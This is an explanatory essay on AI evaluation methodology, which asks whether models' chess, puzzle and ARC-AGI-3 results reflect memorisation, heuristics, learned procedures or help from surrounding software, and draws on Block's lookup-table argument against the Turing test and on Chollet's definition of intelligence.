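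In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* (ICML 2026 workshop), Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions, half from standard games and half from atomic games. In every position, the best move under standard rules was a severe blunder under atomic rules, so a model that defaulted to standard chess moves would do badly.

The models chose a move for the same board under standard rules and under atomic rules. On average, their moves reduced the player's chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules. For example, a model that loses 3 percentage points per move in standard chess would lose about 6 to 14 points in atomic chess.

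The models' play collapsed when Co and Konuganti left the stated rule out of the prompt, so they were using the rule. More reasoning narrowed the gap without closing it. The models could apply the rule some of the time, so ignorance of it doesn't fully explain the gap. What they had learned from standard chess also interfered.

*Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* describes cases in which a model correctly reasoned that a move would be bad under atomic rules and then played it anyway, even though the system prompt contained the exact rule. The researchers found these cases by reading the models' written reasoning, which may not match the computation that chose the move. Even so, the correct conclusion was in the text, available to the model when it gave its answer. The errors resemble the forgotten puzzles in Leela's network, where a middle layer ranked the right move first but later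 layers ranked another move above it.

Co and Konuganti call this behaviour "policy-level memorisation". The term covers more than stored answers. The models are unlikely to have memorised a standard-chess reply to each of the 100 boards from atomic games. A heuristic that favours moves such as capturing an undefended piece would lead to the same mistakes.

The size of the effect also depends on the choice of positions. The effect was hidden when the researchers compared positions without selecting those where the rules of standard and atomic chess conflict. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* therefore presents the selected positions as a test of worst-case performance. The ratios of 2.1 to 4.6 do not estimate how much worse the models would play in an average game of atomic chess. Atomic chess may also be harder than standard chess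 even for a player with no habits from it, because a single capture can change much of the board.

### A small network that solves unseen puzzles

Tang (2026) argues in *Generalization or Memorization?* that pattern-matching explains much of the success of language models trained on chess. To show how far a simple system can get, he trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters that reads a position one character at a time and predicts the best move. It learned only from pairs of positions and moves, without explanations or ordinary text.

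He trained three versions and tested them on 300 puzzles with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves. The puzzles contain 600 positions in which the network has to find a move.

| Training data | Positions | Correct moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles and engine games | 13,395,738 | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Puzzles only | 13,341,057 | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| Engine games only | 54,681 | 2.2% | 28.3% |

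The percentages of correct moves are the midpoints of confidence intervals, so they are slightly closer to 50% than the raw results. The intervals imply that the best version got about 85% of moves right and the version trained on engine games about 1.7%.

The table does not establish that practice on games fails to help with puzzles. The puzzle version had 244 times as many training positions, so the difference could come from the amount of data as much as from its kind. Tang also trained the engine-games version for 25 billion characters and the others for 500 billion, so the engine-games version saw each position about 12 times as often as the puzzle version did. Repeating a small set of examples many times favours memorisation, as in the small addition networks. Of the engine-games version's moves, 28.3% were legal, which suggests that it had not even learned how the pieces move.

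The puzzle version of KinGPT may have had enough room to store its training answers. Recording one of about 30 legal moves takes roughly 5 bits, so 13.3 million best moves take about 65 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, KinGPT could hold 90 million bits. Storage estimates nearly ruled out a memorised table for the much larger chess network trained on 15.3 billion scores, but they don't for KinGPT. Such a table would not have helped with the exact test positions, though, because Tang removed them from the puzzle training data.

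What KinGPT does can reasonably be called "pattern-matching" if the term means interpolating between training puzzles. The test puzzles came from the same Lichess collection, so many must closely resemble the training puzzles. But the term can also suggest that the network recalls old answers, which the test makes unlikely. A high score on unseen puzzles also doesn't rule out a more general procedure, such as the look-ahead that Leela's network showed signs of.

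Tang didn't examine KinGPT's internals, and he didn't test it on random boards or on pairs of positions that differ in one decisive detail, so his results can't show which of these mechanisms it uses.

The results do support Tang's narrower point about what puzzle scores measure. KinGPT got 70.3% of first moves right across 20 types of puzzle, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model that writes out its reasoning. Tang had to use different puzzles of the same types, but the gap is large. On mate-in-one puzzles, KinGPT's raw result was about 87%. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), which introduced C1-4B, reports scores of 84% for Gemini 3 Pro and 96% for GPT-5 on a different, small sample of such puzzles. A network that can only output chess moves can therefore score about as well as a general model, so the score alone is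 poor evidence that a model can explain a position or play a good game.

### New puzzles and whole games

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids the problem of old test positions by generating new ones. In each game, a program plays the first six moves for both sides at random, then lets Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Afterwards, full-strength Stockfish searches for positions where the weakened version missed the single best move. The program leaves out obvious captures, and the final test has 100 positions.

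At launch in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40% of them. Epoch AI published version 2 on 14 October 2026 and reran the models it could, and their scores were broadly similar to those in version 1. It made the change partly because several Claude configurations had often used up their tokens without submitting a move, which also affected Claude's result on random boards. Version 2 prompts a model to continue if it reaches its own output limit, and to answer immediately if it uses up the full budget of a million tokens.

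Five people also tried about 20 of the puzzles each:

| Player's rating | Solved | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 15 of 20 | 2.0 minutes |
| 2265 | 10 of 20 | 3.2 minutes |
| 2035 | 15 of 20 | Not reported |
| 2000 (online) | 8 of 20 | 6.8 minutes |
| 1700 | 9 of 19 | 6.5 minutes |

Together they solved 58%, so even strong players find these positions difficult. The baseline is too small to match a model's score to a human rating. With 20 puzzles, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, which may be why the player rated 2035 did better than the one rated 2265. The sample was also somewhat harder than the full test, at least for AI models, which scored an average of 5.4 points lower on it.

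People who understand chess also fail many of these puzzles, so a low score on the test does not mean that a model was relying on memory. A high score would rule out recall of the exact positions but not the use of familiar patterns, because most of each game is ordinary engine play.

In whole games, models also reach positions they could not have memorised. Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games of good but varied moves and found that after about move nine, the positions no longer appeared in the master database. The online leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates playing strength from complete games, and its November 2026 results include several newer models.

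| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, none | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, medium | 1085 | 688–1482 | 22 | 100% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 201 | 112–289 | 214 | 91.9% |

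The intervals are wide, especially for the newest models, so the models' order could change. But the difference between the two GPT-5 settings is much too large to be chance. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 ranks below the leaderboard's random-move program, which has a fixed rating of 400. Most of the results in the study by Pleiss and colleagues come from models at their lowest reasoning setting, so those results are a poor guide to what the same models can do with more reasoning. A rating near 2000 would be very hard to reach by recalling sequences that end around move nine.

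GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is a surprising exception because it plays well without writing out its reasoning. The ordinary chat version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is rated −500 on the same leaderboard, and only 47.8% of its moves are legal at the first attempt. Pleiss and colleagues used the chat version as the starting point for their comparison of GPT generations, so part of the improvement they measured may be due to starting with a model that was unusually weak at chess for its time.

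## Whose capability is measured when a model works with other software?

A chess rating listed under a model's name sometimes measures a whole system that includes other software. The software that runs the games may list the legal moves, reject bad ones or give the model access to a second network that is much better at chess. To find out what one component contributes, researchers have to change it and measure again.

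Evaluators can remove a component, which is ablation on a larger scale. They can also replace it with something that does the same job, weaken it, or test it alone. Testing it alone is easy to forget. If a system scores 90% and one of its components scores 95% alone, the other components have not raised the score.

Chess engines are easy to weaken because one setting limits how many positions they examine. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, used Stockfish as an opponent at four settings. It was rated 1978 when it examined 10 positions per move, 2085 with 100, 2597 with 1,000 and 2838 with 3,000. Only the amount of search changed, so it accounts for the whole 860-point difference.

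### A language model with a chess network inside

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University built Queen, a system that plays chess and explains its moves in ordinary language. It joins two trained networks. A Leela network with 240 million parameters reads the position, and SmolLM3-3B, a small general language model with little or no chess training, writes the explanation and names a move. Connecting layers with about 470 million parameters let the language model use Leela's internal activity as it writes. Queen does not search during play, and the Leela network learned to judge positions in training, so Queen's chess "engine" is not a set of hand-written rules.

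The researchers trained the system in three steps:

1. They kept both networks fixed and trained the connecting layers on questions with exact answers, such as which pieces would attack a certain square after a given move.
2. They trained the system on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It then had a rating of 1782.
3. They repeated a cycle seven times. The system analysed the positions after its three most promising moves, a separate language model merged these analyses into one explanation of the original position, and the system trained on the result. Stockfish filtered out bad explanations and supplied a move when all three candidates were mistakes.

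The finished Queen reached 2697, compared with 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played without a chess network.

Queen's ratings of 2697 with the Leela engine and 514 without it come from different stages of training. Bhaskar and colleagues removed Leela from the system as it stood after the second step, because the later rounds were expensive to repeat. A news article, Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), nonetheless subtracts one rating from the other and concludes that removing the engine lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points.

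| System after the second step | Rating | Puzzles where the first move was not a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without Leela's network | 514 | 9.7% |
| With Leela's network, but without the first training step | 514 | 1.3% |

The test gives a rating of 514 to a system that loses all 32 of its games, so removing Leela lowered the rating by at least 1,268 points. The researchers removed only Leela's processing of the position. They still gave the language model a written list of where the pieces were and trained it on the same questions.

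In the last row of the table, Leela's network was present, but the language model had not learned to read it, and the system again lost every game. On the puzzles, removing Leela lowered the score by 64.2 percentage points, and skipping the first training step lowered it by 72.6. These drops add up to 136.8 points, although the complete system scored only 73.9%. They show that both were necessary, but they are not shares of the credit, because when a result depends on several things at once, taking away any one of them destroys most of it.

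The Leela network has a rating of 2987 when tested alone, according to Novaknown's account of the paper. At that level it would score about 84% against Queen. Adding the language model let the system give explanations but made it a weaker player.

Novaknown's summary, that the grandmaster is Leela, reasonably describes where most of the chess skill came from, but it leaves out the 915 points the system gained in the third step. The Leela network apparently stayed the same throughout, so that gain came from the rest of the system learning to use it better, guided by Stockfish's corrections.

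The ratings are also less exact than they look. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on another chess network, gives a margin of error of about 70 points either way for 100 games, which implies roughly 125 points for 32 games. Queen's fall from 2539 to 2434 in one training round could easily be chance. The drop after removing Leela is far too large to be chance.

### Does Queen only repeat Leela's move?

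Queen could be copying Leela's preferred move and adding an explanation afterwards. To check this, Bhaskar and colleagues collected 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. Queen and Leela chose different moves in 53.8% of them, which the researchers take as a sign that Queen does not simply copy Leela's choice.

The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because a slightly inaccurate copy of Leela would also often choose a different move when several are almost equally good. Positions in which Leela's first choice is a mistake would be a better test, because a copy would tend to repeat the mistake.

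Queen's lead over ordinary language models shrinks when the test covers more than the first move. On puzzles, its first move avoided a mistake 91.6% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the whole line of play each system predicted, the figures were 68.8% and 66.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the written explanations. For accurate use of chess ideas, it gave Queen 2.76 out of 5, Gemini 3.30 and itself 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor choice of judge because it was also a competitor, but it scored Queen below Gemini as well.

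Bhaskar and colleagues also replaced the explanations from Sol, one of Queen's teachers, with text that a program assembled from templates and Stockfish's old hand-written features. This version of Queen started at 2115 instead of 1782 and was still ahead three rounds later, at 2497 to 2346. Queen therefore did not need Sol's explanations to become strong. The comparison doesn't show that hand-written features are better teachers, because the program that assembled the text chose its moves by searching with Stockfish's neural network.

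### A checker that already knows the answer

Software can also help a model by checking its answers. Tang, who trained the small puzzle network KinGPT, tested this with several language models on positions from checkmate puzzles. One check rejected illegal moves, and another used Stockfish to reject legal moves that did not improve the position. After each rejection, the model received an explanation and could try again, up to ten tries in total per position.

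The table shows the percentage of positions in which each model found a correct move and the percentage in which it gave at least one legal move. RedPajama and OpenLLaMa are general models with 3 billion parameters. ChessGPT-Base is RedPajama with further training on chess games and writing about chess.

| Model and measure | One try | Ten tries, unchecked | Up to ten tries with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
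| RedPajama, correct | 1.2 | 2.0 | 21.2 |
| RedPajama, legal | 19.3 | 50.8 | 95.3 |
| OpenLLaMa, correct | 0.7 | 3.8 | 12.1 |
| OpenLLaMa, legal | 5.5 | 51.5 | 81.3 |
| ChessGPT-Base, correct | 27.9 | 58.7 | 33.8 |
| ChessGPT-Base, legal | 83.7 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

RedPajama's rise from 1.2% to 21.2% reflects both the checker and nine extra tries. The fair comparison is with ten unchecked tries, counted as a success if any one is right. Those reached 2.0% for correct moves and 50.8% for legal ones, so the checker still made a large difference.

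However, besides rejecting illegal moves, the checker listed the legal ones in its replies. Tang prints two examples, one with 50 legal moves and one with 33. Suppose a program uses its first try on an illegal move and then picks nine different moves from the list at random. If only one move is right, the program will find it 18% of the time in the first position and 27% in the second. RedPajama's 21.2% lies between the two, so the model may have contributed little more than the ability to copy moves from a list. Giving a random program the same replies would show how much, if anything, RedPajama added.

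Stockfish found the right move in every test position, even when limited to 0.05 seconds. RedPajama with Stockfish as its checker is therefore a far weaker player than Stockfish alone. Using software as a checker makes more sense when verifying an answer is much easier than finding one. Proof-checking software, for example, can confirm each step of a mathematical proof but cannot discover the proof, so the model has to supply it.

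The same checker hindered ChessGPT-Base, which did much better with ten unchecked tries, so the value of a component depends on the model it works with. Tang suggests that a checker helps a model less if the model has already absorbed some of the checker's knowledge in training. That would explain a small benefit, but not a fall from 58.7% to 33.8%. The long replies may have interfered with the model's play, because it had trained on a different kind of text.

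Software can also make illegal moves impossible. Badanin's system uses a chess library to track the board and chooses only from legal moves, so, as he points out, he does not measure legality. UofTCSSLab instructs users of C1-4B, the explaining model that KinGPT outscored on puzzles, to include the legal moves in the prompt (*C1-4B*). A perfect record of legal moves is therefore no evidence that Badanin's network has learned the rules, and a good record for C1-4B is weaker evidence than the same record would be for a model that receives only the position.

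### One model in two harnesses

A checker judges a model's answers, but other software affects only what the model can see and remember. A model's harness is the software that supplies its inputs, memory and tools and handles its outputs. Changing the harness greatly affected the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people.

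ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness, used for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other used context management designed by OpenAI, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compressed long conversations to fit the context window. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the percentage scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

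| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best results, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between the two harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 61.5 points when reasoning effort is set to none.

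One reading is that the harness supplied the ability. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this view, citing the bottom row of the table. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness than at maximum effort in the standard one.

Alternatively, the standard harness may have concealed an ability Astra already had. OpenAI had made this argument in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness used at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), preserving the reasoning and compressing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI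 uses both settings in its own products.

TNW's headline goes too far. OpenAI's context management contains no rules for the games and chooses no actions, whereas Stockfish in Tang's experiment could calculate the right move. Everything the harness preserved came from the games or from Astra's own work. Sol scored 38.3% with the same two settings, about 60 points below Astra, so good context management is not enough by itself. The comparison is only approximate, because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games and ARC Prize's results for Astra come from a set it does not publish in full.

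OpenAI's explanation is also limited, because Astra could write notes in the standard harness and still missed more than a third of the available score at maximum effort. It had not shown that it could choose what to record well enough to play these games without further help. ARC Prize regards that ability as part of the test and expects a future general AI to manage under those conditions.

A score reported without its harness can therefore mislead. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with a score of 99.9% for the model and does not mention the harness there. TNW notes that many reports compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's best score in that harness was 62.7%, so changing the model alone accounts for about 55 points of the 92-point gap.

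### Programs that the model writes

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a program for finding routes. It then wrote programs to handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

When a trained model writes a program to work out a move, the program follows explicit instructions, as a hand-written engine does. The test then measures the model's ability to choose a suitable procedure and write it correctly. ARC Prize calls such results the combined performance of the model and its tools, and warns against comparing them directly with the results of its human testers, who could not run code.

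If a model writes a line of code to add two fifty-digit numbers, a correct total shows that it recognised the task and wrote the right instruction, but not whether it could add the numbers within its own layers. The computer also avoids the small errors that accumulate when a model works through a long sum column by column.

The model may have memorised the program, as with the standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi. Route-finding is also a common programming exercise, so Astra may have recalled that part. The code for guards and patrols is better evidence of a new procedure, because it depended on rules that Astra had to discover during the game.

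An evaluator can run the saved program on new mazes without the model. The program should succeed if it contains a general method, but it will fail if it is a fixed list of moves for one maze. Repeating the original test without the code tool then shows how much the model can do on its own.

### Hand-written rules inside a network

Astra is a trained network that writes explicit rules. People can also turn explicit rules into a network. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) presents a compiler that takes a program written by people and calculates, without any training, the weights of a transformer that carries it out.

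The programmer uses a language called RASP, whose operations correspond roughly to those of a transformer. In a program that reverses a text of n symbols, with positions numbered from 0 to n − 1, position i has to copy the symbol from position n − 1 − i. In a text of five symbols, position 0 copies from position 4, position 1 from position 3, and so on. Tracr writes these pairings into the transformer's attention heads.

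*Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains that Tracr can also put a lookup table into a network if the function has a limited set of inputs. In principle, a programmer could build a transformer that contains every answer for addition modulo 113 without training it on any of them. A system can therefore be a neural network without having learned anything.

Lindner and colleagues made Tracr, which compiles programs into network weights, to test tools for looking inside networks. Because they know the program, they can check whether a tool finds it. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the original program from compiled weights. The model reproduced the program exactly in more than 30% of cases, and more than 70% of its programs did the same job as the original. Thurnherr and Riesen attribute this partly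 to the simple form of compiled weights, so the method may not work on trained networks.

That simple form is not a reliable sign of whether a network came from a compiler or from training. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to translate compiled transformers into ones whose weights have the same statistical distribution as those of trained networks. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes earlier work in the opposite direction by Friedman and others, who trained a restricted type of transformer that people can convert into a readable program.

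There is little reason to suspect that a large language model came from a compiler. Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a complete one with Tracr. For a small network, the developer's training records are better evidence of its origin than its answers or the appearance of its weights.

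## What does each finding allow an evaluator to conclude?

For some tasks, only results matter, and an evaluator doesn't need to know how a system produces its answers. An endgame table, for example, covers a fixed set of positions, so someone who had checked every entry would know exactly how it will perform.

A test usually covers only a small sample of the questions a system will face later. Knowing whether the system memorised answers, learned a procedure or follows hand-written rules helps the evaluator predict how it will handle the rest.

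The objection also has a philosophical version. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of behaviour, now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) explains the dispute over the Turing test by comparing having a cold with being fluent in a language. A child can fake the symptoms of a cold to stay off school without having the germ that causes real colds. But someone who speaks perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking fluency, because fluency means being able to speak like that. People who accept the test think intelligence is like fluency, while people who reject the test think intelligence is like a cold.

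### A machine that stores every conversation

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued against the test with an imaginary machine. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one side's remarks are sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. The machine then works as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
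2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and continues in the same way.

Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

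Shieber traces the basic idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who pointed out in 1956 that a machine with a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without matching our usual idea of it. Block later worked out the example in detail and answered many objections.

Block considers the lookup machine unintelligent because its processing is extremely simple, not because of its origin. If people built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, he would credit the machine with its own intelligence, just as we credit children with theirs, whatever their parents contributed. In the lookup machine, a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance, but Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come into existence by accident.

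Block also describes a man named Jones who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. Anyone who saw only one board would badly misjudge his ability. The example applies equally to a language model that passes on a chess engine's moves.

### Could such a table exist?

Block considers the objection that his machine is far too big. He cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. A smaller machine could store a single reply to each of the judge's remarks, so only the judge's 50 sentences would create new branches. That still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

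Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to respond sensibly, even an imaginary counterexample refutes the definition.

Shieber accepts this but asks what a real machine could do. Every extra bit of information in the judge's questions doubles the number of possible question sequences, so a table of replies soon outgrows any available storage. English carries about five bits per word. The table below shows how much questioning is needed before the number of sequences exceeds the storage capacity of the universe, using Shieber's estimates of that capacity and a speaking rate of 200 words per minute.

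| Assumed capacity of the universe | Information in the questions | Words | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹²⁰ bits (based on later physics) | 400 bits | 80 | 24 seconds |
| 10²⁰⁰ bits (a generous upper limit) | 660 bits | 130 | 40 seconds |
| 10¹²⁰⁰ bits (in case the limit is far too low) | 4,000 bits | 800 | 4 minutes |

The conclusion barely depends on the physics, because even if the generous limit were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the judge would need only a few more minutes.

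To expose a table, the judge also has to choose questions that the programmers could not predict. Size alone is not enough, because a machine could store replies to just the questions it will receive. Shieber compares choosing unpredictable questions to throwing darts at random at a partly red board. If most land on red, most of the board is probably red.

Suppose a machine can answer at most half of all possible questions. The chance that it answers more than 75% of k randomly chosen questions is then less than

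e^(−k/16)

A machine that can answer fewer than half of all the possible questions has less than about a 1 in 500 chance of passing a test of 100 questions, and less than about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance with 1,000 questions. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly answer at least half of them. No table could hold that many replies, so the machine must produce its answers in some way other than looking them up.

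This reasoning is also useful for ordinary tests, as long as the model has not already seen the sample. The result applies only to the set of questions from which the sample was drawn. A thousand randomly chosen school mathematics problems can show that a model solves most problems of that kind, but they are little evidence of how well it would do at research mathematics.

Shieber makes a similar point about a "cooked demo", in which the questioner stays on topics that the program handles well. The transcript may impress a reader who doesn't know how the questioner chose the topics. Readers of a published score similarly have to trust that the test was fair.

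### What survives of each side

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often present Block's machine as a decisive objection to the test. It does refute the claim that sensible behaviour logically guarantees intelligence, as Shieber concedes. Complete tables also exist for small tasks, such as addition modulo 113 and chess endings with a few pieces, so a real system could do these tasks by looking up the answers.

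Shieber's reply holds as a claim about evidence. If a system of realistic size succeeds on a very wide range of unpredictable questions, a complete table can't explain its success. Block can still point out that a limit on size is a fact about the inside of the machine, so anyone who adds that limit to the definition of intelligence has accepted that behaviour alone is not enough.

The argument from size doesn't show what the system uses instead of a table. Block suggests that a machine might do as well as most people by combining a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist using hand-written rules triggered by key words. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program replied with a question about the father. Weizenbaum's secretary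 asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, but people who set out to explore its limits soon found them.

Nobody has shown that such a mixture would pass a demanding test. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) therefore says that the table in Block's argument must be exhaustive and must not rely on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". This is fair, because a complete table would succeed by definition, but someone who claims that a few tricks are enough has to show that they work.

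A compact mechanism might not be intelligent either. Block imagines a computer that replies as a particular person would by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body. It could keep replying for years without needing an ever-growing table. Block thinks this computer would not be intelligent, though he admits his argument is incomplete. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this, because if the calculation is accurate, the computer will do as well on new questions as the person would.

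### Skill and the ability to learn

An evaluator who finds that a system has a general procedure for one task may still be able to conclude little about its ability to learn another. François Chollet, an AI researcher, makes this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He points out that developers can give a system skill at a task by building in knowledge (priors) or supplying huge amounts of training data (experience). With no limit on either, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still have almost no ability to generalise.

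Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, and treats skill itself as only the output of that process. A measure of intelligence has to account for the system's priors, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise to those tasks.

Deep Blue's chess skill came from knowledge its designers built in, while the network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from billions of scored moves. Both play very well, but neither result shows how quickly the system could learn a different game. AlphaZero's method did transfer to Go and shogi, but each game needed a new training run.

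Suppose systems A and B both learn to win 80% of their games in a new board game, A after 50 practice games and B after 50,000. If they started with the same knowledge, A is the more efficient learner, although a test of skill would rate them equally. If A had already trained on 500 similar games, the comparison would be unfair, because much of its learning happened before those 50 practice games.

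This makes Chollet's measure hard to apply to commercial models. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to that measure than a chess rating does, because it rewards players for learning unfamiliar games in few actions. But to interpret GPT-6 Astra's scores on it, an evaluator would also need to know how much practice the model had with similar games during training.

Chollet's definition is also open to dispute. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. An evaluator can use Chollet's argument without adopting his definition. The argument limits what a high score implies about other tasks, but the skill is still real, and a system that learned it slowly may still do the job.

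### Grades of understanding

Debates about whether a model "understands" a subject often treat the answer as yes or no. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to mean grasping how things are connected, and they distinguish three grades of it in language models:

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing through a shared internal representation, which researchers call a feature.
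- State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a compact circuit, as in the small networks that learned to add.

For example, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers forced its activity to ten times the normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. This showed that the feature affected the model's output, which a successful probe alone would not have shown.

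Each grade supports a different prediction. If a model has a single feature for the bridge, it should recognise the bridge about as well when a question is translated or reworded. If it has also learned when the bridge opened, it should be able to give the date in answer to many different questions. Neither would let it work out the opening date of a bridge it had never read about, because that would require a principle that covers unseen cases, and opening dates don't follow one.

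Higher mechanisms don't replace the lower ones. Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanisms perform a particular task, rather than where language models as a class belong on the scale. Finding a circuit for addition in a model is no evidence that the same model answers legal questions from principles.

Someone who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience will not accept these grades as understanding. The predictions about performance don't depend on that dispute.

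### What each mechanism predicts

The table shows what an evaluator should expect from a system that relies mainly on one mechanism. The last column applies when people wrote an exact procedure. Hand-written rules of thumb, such as ELIZA's, behave more like the heuristics in the second column.

| | Memorised answers | Partial heuristics | Learned general procedure | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
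| **New items** | Wrong, unless they resemble stored ones | Right where the heuristics fit | Mostly right within the range it covers | Right wherever the rules apply |
| **Harder items** | Wrong, unless stored | Worse as more exceptions arise | The method still applies, but errors may build up | Right until time, memory or a built-in limit runs out |
| **Changed rules** | The old answer returns | Old habits interfere | May adapt, especially with examples | No change until someone edits the rules |
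| **Pattern of errors** | Answers that fit a different question | Similar errors on similar items | Slips, often more frequent in long tasks | The same error every time, traceable in the code |
| **Extending the ability** | More stored answers | More heuristics or exceptions | Training on a wider range | More work by programmers |
| **Success on other tasks** | Almost no evidence | Weak evidence for similar tasks | Evidence for tasks that use the same procedure | Evidence only for tasks the rules cover |

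These are tendencies, and a real system often combines traits from several columns. Finding the weekday of a date is a practical example. An ordinary year has 52 weeks and one day, so a date moves forward by one weekday each year, or by two if a leap day comes in between. Every fourth year is a leap year, except years such as 1900 and 2100, which are divisible by 100 but not by 400.

A system that had only memorised famous dates might know that the first Moon landing, on 20 July 1969, was on a Sunday, but it would have to guess the weekday of an ordinary date from the same year. A system with the heuristic "every fourth year is a leap year" would get every date from March 1900 to February 2100 right, so even a thousand test dates from that period could not distinguish it from a system that had learned the full rule.

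The difference appears on 1 March 2100, which will be a Monday. The heuristic gives Tuesday because it wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year, and its answers stay one day late until the end of February 2200. This regular error is more informative than the score because it shows which part of the rule is missing. It doesn't show where the faulty rule came from, since a programmer who forgot the exception would have caused the same errors.

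Changing the rules can give a misleading result here. Suppose the evaluator asks which day 1 March 2100 would be if 2100 were a leap year. The heuristic gives Tuesday, which is correct under the new rule even though the system did not apply it. The evaluator should therefore ask the question under both the old and new rules and check that the answer changes.

Extending the ability also takes different kinds of work. A programmer can add the exception for 2100 in one line of code, whereas a table needs a new entry for every new date. Block's lookup machine has the same problem, because its programmers would have to revise the stored conversations periodically to keep it up to date with current events.

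### How much one result should change an evaluator's mind

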